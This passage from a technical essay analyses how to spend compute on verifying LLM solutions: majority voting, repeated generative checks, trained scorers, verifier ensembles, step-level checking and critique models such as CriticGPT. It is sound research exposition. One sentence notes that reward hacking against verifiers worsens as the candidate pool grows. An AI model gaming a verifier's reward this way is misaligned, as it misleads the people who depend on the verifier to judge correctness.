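| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | not given | 2.5% at 256× |

Every row shows a gain, but some of the gains are tiny. A gain of 2.5% amounts to fewer than two of the 64 questions in the GPQA experiment, and less than one of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

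Verification eventually outperforms majority voting because voting stops improving as solutions are added. In the main experiment, it levelled off at around 128 solutions. A developer gains more from generating extra solutions until that point, after which verification can be the better choice even if it uses compute inefficiently.

Repeated checking helps most on hard problems. Majority voting fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, even if some of its solutions are right. On the hardest level of MATH, 32 checks per solution raised accuracy by up to 30% relative to majority voting. In most cases the verifier needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which accounts for much of the compute. A better-trained verifier needs fewer checks. Montgomery and colleagues argue that discriminative verifiers are more practical at realistic budgets.

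### How fast should the number of checks grow?

A developer who has decided to use a generative verifier still has to divide the budget between solutions and checks. Singhi and colleagues estimated the best division for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 checks per solution. They fixed the number of solutions, increased the number of checks, and plotted accuracy against compute. After doing this for every number of solutions, they smoothed the curves and found which number gave the highest accuracy at each budget. Finally, they fitted a power law to those best numbers, and then did the same for checks. The result was

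S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the compute, the best number of solutions is therefore about 3.7 times as large and the best number of checks about 2.5 times as large. The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks.

The exact values are less certain. Once there are more than a few checks per solution, total compute is roughly λSV, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. The three pairs add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. If the budget grew a hundredfold, following the last pair exactly would exceed it by about 74%.

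The exponents also don't determine the initial split between solutions and checks. A developer who starts with two solutions and 16 checks of each could follow the same growth rates as one who starts with 16 solutions and two checks of each. Nor do the exponents show that checking is worthwhile, since majority voting beat every split between solutions and checks at small budgets. All three fits come from MATH, and a different verifier or subject could change them.

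### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested self-checking on a much larger scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 solutions per question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly.

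| Benchmark (questions) | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, repeated checks alone did slightly worse than majority voting, and all of the improvement came from the comparisons. On the reasoning puzzles, nearly all of the improvement came from the repeated checks.

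A verifier can find a correct answer that a vote would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The verifier scored the correct solution at 98%, compared with 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the most common answer.

These comparisons do not give each method the same compute. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure writes about 130 million tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the time. Solutions are at most 8,192 tokens long, so the same number of tokens would be enough for more than 15,000 further solutions. Those solutions would probably not have helped majority voting. Voting over 1,000 solutions was no better overall than voting over 200, and on AIME voting over 10,000 was no more accurate than voting over 50. The study's results are therefore consistent with Singhi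 and colleagues' conclusion that checks are worth the compute once more solutions no longer improve voting, but they don't show that checks are worth it at ordinary budgets.

Zhao and colleagues also found that selection can become easier as the number of solutions grows. They looked at questions that majority voting got wrong but that had at least one correct solution among the candidates. With the number of checks fixed, accuracy on these questions rose with the number of solutions. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written, and so easier for a verifier to recognise. Reward hacking has the opposite effect on accuracy and gets worse as the pool grows. Which effect is stronger depends on the verifier and the task.

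### Results from newer models

Checking still uses a great deal of compute with newer reasoning models. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier that can decline to certify an answer with self-consistency on Qwen3-14B. The verifier used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, while a single solution used 5,284 and 795. The same compute is enough for 8 solutions counting only output tokens, or 19 counting both. Pooled over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the verifier certified were correct (88%). When all eight solutions gave the same answer, it was correct in 29 of 35 cases (83%). With so few cases, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance.

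*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a more favourable result for verification at small budgets. A trained Qwen3-8B verifier scores two candidates, and the pipeline generates more only if the verifier rejects both. With a low limit on the number of candidates, this was more accurate than majority voting. With a high limit, it was about as accurate and used between a third and all of the tokens that majority voting used. For Qwen3-32B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, it reached 77% accuracy with three-quarters of majority voting's tokens. Much of the saving comes from stopping early, which majority voting with a fixed number of solutions can't do. The result is consistent with that of Singhi and colleagues, who tested many checks of every solution.

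Repeated checks are more useful for proofs, which have no final answer to vote on, but they still reach a limit. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, to choose among candidate proofs. Selection improved up to 32 checks per proof and then levelled off.

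They reduced the number of checks by holding a knockout tournament first. On one hard problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, they generated 256 proofs, narrowed them to 16 through pairwise comparisons, and checked each of the 16 proofs 32 times. This takes about 750 calls to the verifier, instead of the 8,192 needed to check every proof 32 times. The method chose a correct proof half the time, while the baseline without this extra compute never did. A single problem can't show how well the method works in general, but it makes sense to save repeated checks for candidates that have a chance of being chosen.

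### Why repeated checks make the same mistakes

Averaging removes errors that vary from run to run. It cannot remove an error that the verifier makes every time. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of each kind there is. Take a correct and a wrong solution, and let q be the probability that the pipeline ranks the wrong one above the correct one. They split q into two parts:

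q = q² + q(1 − q).

They call q² the squared bias and q(1 − q) the variance. In the earlier example with a persuasive wrong solution, where a coin flip breaks ties, q rises from 0.55 with one check to 0.82 with 32. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.15 while the squared bias rises from 0.30 to 0.68, so the ranking becomes more stable but less accurate.

Buvanesh and colleagues estimated the bias and variance in ranking error for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, using 128 solutions per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. As they used more compute for checking, variance generally kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. From this trend, they estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Even with their best method, the accuracy of the selected answer levelled off at an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage. For Gemini 3.1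 Pro, a much stronger model, the gap was about 9 points with eight attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

Correlation offers another way to measure the same problem. If n verdicts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce the variance of the average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts would. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky test in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At ρ = 0.95, even unlimited repeats are worth only 1.05 independent verdicts. At ρ = 0.7, nine are worth 1.4.

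Their smallest judge was correct 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting had little chance of helping a judge that does worse than a coin flip, so their predictions across all the juries made up of one repeated judge are better evidence. On LLMBar, a formula that assumes independent errors missed the accuracy of these juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and one that includes the measured correlation missed it by 0.8.

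Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one item on average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on about 92% of 400 comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes.

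These figures describe how much the average varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the figures don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, more than any other panel they compared on those items. Yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding weaker judges makes the errors more independent, but it also adds errors. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly found that mixing judges of proofs rarely beat the best single judge.

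### When more votes lower precision

Extra votes can make a verifier worse as well as fail to improve it. Iyengar gives the exact condition for a verifier that accepts a candidate when most of k checks do. Let T_k and F_k be its true and false acceptance rates. For a problem with solve rate p, the precision ceiling is then

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k).

Going from one check to k lowers this ceiling exactly when

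F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive. Each check accepts a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.75 and any other wrong answer with probability 0.05, so a single check accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many checks accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others, which raises the share to 60%. If every check accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, voting has no effect on correct answers, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

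Voting can help even when it increases false acceptances. If each check instead accepts each correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many checks raises true acceptances from 60% to 100%. The ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53, even though the verifier also accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using verdicts from eight language models. Each call went to one of the eight at random. The table compares the verdict of one call with the majority verdict of nine calls.

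| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | stays at 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly kept the wrong answers. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more often about wrong answers, and the vote removed many of them, for a gain of 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Repeating calls to one judge would probably have gained less, because a single model's errors are strongly correlated.

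The GPQA gains compare equal numbers of candidates, so they don't account for the compute used by the extra calls. If a call uses as much compute as generating a candidate, 16 candidates with nine calls each use 160 units, the same as 80 candidates with one call each. Iyengar therefore also compared policies at equal total budgets. On GPQA, always making one call per candidate fell 2.6 points short of the best choice in hindsight, and always making nine fell 3.8 points short. On MATH-500, the shortfalls were 0.1 and 1.7 points. A rule that Iyengar adapted from the exponents of Singhi and colleagues did almost as well as possible on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA.

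A developer can find out which case applies by collecting repeated verdicts on a small set of labelled problems. But the estimate has to keep the acceptance rates separate for each problem. When Iyengar first averaged the rates over all GPQA problems, the predicted gain with 64 candidates was 10 points, about twice the actual gain, because the judges' accuracy depends on problem difficulty.

### Better uses of repeated checks

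A majority vote is a poor way to combine checks when the main difficulty is noticing an error. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs with serious mistakes, and it accepted seven. A majority vote over five judgments did not fix this. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) likewise calls majority voting "basically ineffective" for checking proofs. It proposes rejecting a proof if any check reports an error, and finds that this rule's performance keeps improving with more checks.

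Suppose each check independently accepts a correct proof with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.6. A majority vote of nine checks accepts nearly every correct proof, but also 73% of flawed ones. Requiring all nine to pass cuts the share of flawed proofs accepted to 1%, while still accepting 63% of correct ones. The developer can make up for the lost proofs by generating more candidates. The DeepSeek pipeline similarly stopped early only when a proof had passed all 64 checks. Requiring unanimity works only if verifiers rarely invent errors, and it can't catch a flaw that every check misses.

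Comparing candidates with one another can also reduce bias, because differences between two solutions point to possible errors. *V1* (2026) found that pairwise comparisons beat separate checks at equal verification budgets. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score random groups of four, with new groups in each round. In mathematics and puzzles, group scoring raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points over pairwise comparisons or separate checks, whichever was stronger, and matched that method's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less total compute. On programming problems, the best accuracy was about the same, and groups of eight increased the bias. In a preliminary experiment, having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, instead of Qwen3.5-4B itself, also reduced the bias.

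## When is a better verifier worth more than more checks?

Repeated checks can't remove a mistake that a verifier makes every time, but a different verifier may not make that mistake. When more checks stop raising accuracy, a developer can improve the verifier instead of running it again. Some improvements, such as a larger model or a longer check, use more compute on every problem, while training uses compute once and benefits every later problem.

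### A small trained scorer

Montgomery and colleagues tested a very small verifier. They took a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and trained it to score correct solutions above wrong ones. To get training data, they had ten models each attempt 32,000 math problems once and marked the final answers automatically. They discarded problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, since these provide no pair of right and wrong solutions to compare, and trained on 11,420 of the rest. The scorer reads only the final write-up of a solution. Including the long reasoning before it made selection less accurate.

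The table shows accuracy in percent when a 32-billion-parameter model writes 32 candidates per problem.

| How the pipeline chooses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate, no choice | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
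| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the score did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics sets and about the same on GPQA. It beat majority voting everywhere once the researchers combined the two. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that share an answer. The penalty method gives each answer the value

r̄ − α ln N / (n + 1),

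where r̄ is the average score of the n candidates with that answer, N is the total number of candidates, and α is 0.5. Suppose one of 32 candidates gives an unusual answer and scores 0.95, while 15 others agree on an answer and average 0.60. The unusual answer ends up with 0.08 and the common one with 0.49. Best-of-n would have returned the unusual answer.

These gains are small. On AIME 2025, 2.5 percentage points is less than one of the 30 problems. But scoring adds only about 2% to the compute used for sampling, so even a small gain is worth having.

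The researchers compared the scorer with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, and combined its verdicts with the vote in the same way. Checking each of the 32 candidates once with Heimdall takes 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 50% more than sampling them. At equal total compute, one Heimdall check per candidate never overtook the small scorer, even with 128 candidates. Two checks per candidate worked best for Heimdall and overtook the scorer at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes per problem on their hardware. By their operation counts, that budget covers either generating and scoring about 34 candidates or generating eight to nine and checking each twice with Heimdall.

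Below that budget, the scorer's lead depended heavily on how few candidates the generative pipeline had time for. The lead was 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes and 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. The timings imply that the generative pipeline had only one candidate at the shorter time and four at the longer one.

A scorer can also learn how to use agreement among candidates. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a single network layer that processes the generator's internal representations of all candidate answers together. With 64 candidates, it improved accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong baselines. Scoring 16 candidates took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that reads the candidates and writes out its choice. The method requires access to the generator's internals, which a developer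 who buys a model's outputs from another company usually lacks.

### When training pays for itself

Training helps generative verifiers too, and in one experiment it helped far more than adding checks from an untrained verifier. Singhi and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as verifiers on MATH, one given only instructions and two worked examples, and the other trained for their main experiment. The trained version matched the untrained one's accuracy with up to 16 times less compute, and its best accuracy was higher. The compute comparison accounts for the trained version's checks, which could be twice as long.

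The factor of 16 leaves out the compute used for training. Let F be that one-time compute, and let c₀ and c₁ be the compute per problem with the untrained and trained verifiers. Over Q problems, the trained verifier uses F/Q + c₁ per problem, so training pays for itself when

Q > F / (c₀ − c₁).

The training recipe gives a rough value of F, measured in units of the compute the 8-billion-parameter model uses to write one solution. Singhi and colleagues generated four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and GPT-4o checked each solution four times, for a total of 30,000 solutions and 120,000 checks. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o. If it uses ten times as much compute per token and each check is twice as long as a solution, the checks take 2.4 million units. The student model then trains on the data three times. Training on a text takes about three times as many operations as reading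 it, and a solution with its check is as long as three solutions, so training adds at most 3.2 million units. The total, F, is about 5.7 million units.

Suppose the trained verifier needs 144 units per problem, as with 16 solutions and four checks of each. If the untrained one needs 16 times as much, training saves 2,160 units per problem and recovers the compute it used after about 2,600 problems. If the untrained one needs only twice as much, that takes about 39,000 problems. If majority voting reaches the same accuracy with fewer than 144 units, the developer shouldn't use either verifier.

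Nearly all the one-time compute for Montgomery and colleagues' small scorer goes into its training data. If each of the 320,000 solutions takes as much compute as one candidate from a 32-billion-parameter model, the total is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. This is probably too high, since most of the ten models were that size or smaller. Training the scorer takes only about 4 × 10¹⁸. Compared with one generative check of each of 32 candidates, the scorer saves about 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. If the two methods select equally well, the savings exceed the one-time compute after about 6,700 problems, or somewhat fewer if Heimdall's training is also counted. A developer with a store of marked solutions would reach that point much sooner.

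Q includes only the problems that arrive before the verifier needs retraining. Since a verifier's false acceptance rate depends on the generator, a team that changes its generator every few months has less time to recover the training compute.

### Combining weak verifiers

Developers can also download dozens of reward models and judges that other people have trained, though none is reliable alone. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 of these, with up to 72 billion parameters each, in a system called Weaver. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best, and the individual verifiers' selection accuracy differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. A weighted combination beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points when the whole answer key was available for choosing the weights. With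 labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%.

Weaver avoids most of the labelling by estimating each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and let τᵢ and fᵢ be the true and false acceptance rates of verifier i. Verifier i accepts a candidate with probability

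πτᵢ + (1 − π)fᵢ.

If the verifiers' errors are independent once one knows whether a candidate is correct, verifiers i and j both accept it with probability

πτᵢτⱼ + (1 − π)fᵢfⱼ.

The developer can measure both probabilities without labels, and five to ten labelled questions are enough to estimate π. Three verifiers already give six equations for six unknown rates. Weaver searches for the rates that best fit the equations for all its verifiers. Most of the verifiers have to be better than chance, because the equations alone may not distinguish good verifiers from consistently wrong ones.

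Each verdict then changes the odds that a candidate is correct. An acceptance multiplies them by τᵢ/fᵢ and a rejection by (1 − τᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ). Suppose a good verifier has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and two poor ones each have τ = 0.6 and f = 0.5. If the good one accepts and both poor ones reject, the odds change by a factor of 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92. The candidate is now more likely to be correct than before, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

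Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are percentages.

| How the pipeline chooses | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0 | 42.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| Average of ten highly ranked reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 |

The GPQA result depends heavily on how Weaver prepares the scores. It fell to 52.0% both when the researchers accepted every score above 0.5 instead of using labelled questions to set the thresholds, and when they kept the verifiers that Weaver normally discards. No single rule for discarding verifiers was best on both sets. Dropping those that rejected nearly everything gave 93.4% on MATH-500 but only 60.6% on GPQA Diamond.

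Iyengar found a similar split using the scores that the Weaver team released. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call per candidate. Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions instead of the Diamond subset, and candidates from an earlier Llama model, so the 43% does not contradict the 72.1%. But the ensemble and the single judge call chose from the same candidates, and the ensemble did worse despite using far more compute. A developer should therefore test a combined score on labelled examples of the task before relying on it.

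One reason for caution is that Weaver assumes verifiers make errors independently. If several accept the same wrong answer, Weaver counts each acceptance as separate evidence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining up to 15 verifiers improved on the best single one by at most 8.5%, with diminishing gains from each addition. They attribute this to shared errors on hard questions.

Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate is impractical for most uses, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy, used 99.97% less compute for verification, and added 0.57% to the compute used for generation. If the ensemble scores 500 problems to produce the training data, the small model saves almost a whole ensemble run on each later problem, so it recovers the compute spent on that data after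 slightly more than 500 later problems. However, the test used held-out questions from the same benchmark, and a new subject might require new training data.

### Longer checks only where they are needed

A reasoning model can check a solution at length or give a verdict almost immediately. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) found that immediate verdicts used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than long checks on two sets of math problems. But when an untrained model reported an error this way, it was right only 39% to 56% of the time.

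FlexiVe, a 14-billion-parameter verifier, was trained with reinforcement learning to make its fast checks more reliable. It was rewarded for identifying the first wrong step in a solution, or for correctly reporting that there was none, and penalized for writing at length about a solution with no errors. At run time, FlexiVe makes k fast checks of the whole solution. If the share that agree reaches a set threshold, it returns their verdict. Otherwise it makes k/8 slow checks, or one if k is below eight, and uses their result.

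Suppose each solution gets k = 8 fast checks, and each fast check writes one thirtieth as many tokens as a slow one. The eight fast checks together write 27% as much as one slow check, so the method writes less than a slow check of every solution as long as fewer than 73% of solutions need one. But the verifier also has to read each solution. Suppose a solution has 8,000 tokens, a slow check writes 6,000 and a fast check writes 200. One slow check then processes 14,000 tokens. Eight fast checks process 65,600 if each one reads the solution afresh, but only 9,600 if they share the stored text. Without that sharing, the fast checks take nearly five times as much compute as one slow check.

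Agreement among the fast checks can also fail to show which solutions need more attention. If a wrong solution passes all eight, FlexiVe never examines it slowly.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, FlexiVe with eight fast checks was more accurate than the baseline and generated about a third as many tokens. In the revised version of *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also counts operations, FlexiVe outperformed GenPRM-32B, a larger generative verifier, with about 2.3 times fewer operations and a fifteenth of the training data. The full pipeline solved 83.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, but this doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution, because the pipeline also stops the solver once its answer looks complete and asks for a revision when FlexiVe finds an error.

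### Giving the verifier tools

More reasoning is a poor way to fix errors that a calculator would catch. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested how well small Llama models verify calculations with three-digit numbers. As the calculations became longer, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply, while the 3-billion-parameter model's remained stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference.

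Their pipeline puts this check before the usual scoring. The verifier turns each candidate's calculations into a short program, runs it, and compares the output with the candidate's answer. It discards candidates that fail and gives the rest to a reward model, which chooses the best. If a tool rejects half of the wrong answers that a verifier would otherwise accept, it halves the false acceptance rate. In the earlier example, halving that rate raised the precision ceiling from 0.79 to 0.89.

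With this filter, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that sampled several candidates outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH. The smaller model may not use less compute, though, because generating eight solutions with it takes about as many operations as generating one of equal length with the larger model, not counting any checks.

A code interpreter checks only the calculation the verifier gives it. If a candidate sets up the wrong equation and the verifier copies that equation into its program, the program will confirm the wrong answer. Tools therefore help most when many of the errors come from arithmetic or from facts that can be looked up, and least when they come from faulty reasoning.

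### How often to check within a solution

A pipeline can also check a solution while the model is still writing it. A process reward model scores partial solutions, so the pipeline can drop a bad attempt before using compute on the rest of it.

Suppose a solution has 12 steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Without intermediate checks, a complete attempt is correct 6.9% of the time, so the model writes about 175 steps on average before it succeeds. If the pipeline checks every step and rewrites only the ones that fail, the model needs an average of 15 steps and 15 checks. Checking every three steps takes about 23 steps and 8 checks. Checking every step uses less compute than checking every three unless a check takes more than about 1.2 times the compute of writing a step. If the model is right on 95% of steps, that threshold falls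 to 0.17, because there are fewer errors to catch early. Better generators should therefore need less frequent checks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a real process reward model in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Their search scores partial solutions and keeps the best B₁. It extends each by g − 1 steps without checking, writes B₂ alternatives for the next step, and scores the results. With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search, which checks every step, whereas best-of-n checks only complete solutions.

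Let L be the number of steps in a solution, T the number of tokens per step, and P_G and P_V the parameter counts of the generator and verifier. The total number of operations is then

C = 2B₁(L/g)[T(g − 1 + B₂)P_G + B₂P_V].

The table applies this formula to a search with B₁ = 16, B₂ = 4 and L = 12.

| Steps between checks, g | Steps written | Scores computed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 768 |
| 2 | 480 | 384 |
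| 3 | 384 | 256 |
| 4 | 336 | 192 |

Checking every three steps halves the amount of writing, because the model writes alternatives for only one step in three. The formula underestimates the compute for each score by treating it as if the verifier read a single token. Even a verifier that stores what it has already read must read every new token once. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, this reading adds about 21% to the compute for writing at every value of g, so the relative saving stays the same. Frequent checks would be much less attractive if the verifier reread the whole solution each time.

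The best interval between checks in the experiments depended on the generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong model for its size, checking every three steps reached about 88% on MATH-500. Checking every step reached 87.5% and used four times as much compute. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. This matches the prediction from the simple example.

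The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may be more useful on AIME problems, or that the process reward model may be less reliable on them.

They also chose g separately for each difficulty level, using 250 other problems. With 64 candidates, this reached 90.1% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-n, and used about half the compute of either. The gain over a more diverse form of beam search was only 0.9 percentage points, or fewer than five of the 500 problems. The method also relied on the benchmark's difficulty labels, whereas a deployed pipeline would have to estimate difficulty.

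Fewer checks also leave compute for a larger verifier. Chen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every two steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step. The small verifier was the better choice at low compute budgets, but the large one reached higher accuracy at high budgets. Spending the saved compute on a larger verifier generally helped more than generating more alternatives at each step. But a larger verifier did not always justify using a smaller generator. In ordinary beam search, a large generator with a small verifier consistently did better than a small generator with a large verifier, while a more diverse search method generally did better with the large verifier.

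## What does a written critique add to a score?

A discriminative verifier returns only a number, while a critique also describes a fault. The description can help a human or model judge see a flaw they would have missed, and it can help a generator correct its next attempt. A critique may be good for one of these uses and poor for the other. "The second half of the proof contains an error" could be enough for a judge to look there and reject the proof, but it gives the generator little information about what to change.

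### The value of a critique to a judge

Let A₀ be the judge's accuracy with the candidate and its score, and A₁ the accuracy with the critique as well. Suppose the critique costs c in compute and takes t extra minutes to read and check, and a minute of the judge's time costs w. The value of the critique is then

(A₁ − A₀) / (c + wt).

If the judge is a model, reading just uses more compute and t is zero. With a human judge, reading time is a second budget and often the larger one. The short check in the earlier price example cost 10 cents. If a reader who is paid $60 an hour spends three minutes on the result, the reading costs $3. A developer who doubled the compute to save the reader one minute would spend another 10 cents and save $1.

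*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, was the first large test of critiques as help for human judges. The researchers trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries, then asked paid labelers to find faults in new summaries, some of which other labelers had written to contain a hidden flaw. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. Both groups took about the same time, so the gain used almost none of the second budget. The assisted labelers also did not simply accept bad suggestions, since the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of their critiques valid, against 73% for the unassisted labelers.

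Saunders and colleagues did not count the compute for the eight critiques in this experiment. They also had no group of labelers who saw only a score for each summary, so the result shows only that critiques are better than no help, which is a weaker baseline than A₀.

### More critiques find more flaws and invent more

Recall is the share of real flaws that critiques find, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Sampling more critiques raises recall but tends to lower precision. Suppose a program has one real bug, and each critique finds it with probability 0.3 and reports 0.5 invented bugs on average. As more critiques are sampled, the chance of finding the real bug levels off, because later critiques that find it are mostly repeating earlier ones. Invented bugs keep accumulating if each one is different.

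| Critiques | Chance of finding the real bug | Invented bugs | Share of the last critique's new findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.96 | 4.5 | 3% |

OpenAI's next system, CriticGPT, had an explicit setting for this trade-off. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, and then to rate critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used it to train the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

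To write a critique, the system first makes the model quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four such critiques, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the model add another comment to each, again with four samples. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques and returns the one with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of quoted passages.

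A larger m favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that gave between two and five comments on average, but they did not know which would produce the best training data. Filtering 28 samples with the reward model is better than showing a reader all of them, because it removes many invented bugs before anyone spends time on them.

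They did not count the compute used by the search either. In their training data, a critique was about three-quarters as long as the code it discussed, so 28 complete critiques would take about as many tokens as 21 further answers. The search uses fewer tokens than that because later rounds extend earlier critiques. Even 28 complete critiques would cost less than 50 cents at Fable 5.2's prices. The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a review.

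Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft still improved it, and they often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs, a combination CriticGPT could not reach alone at any setting of m.

### Which findings are worth a person's time?

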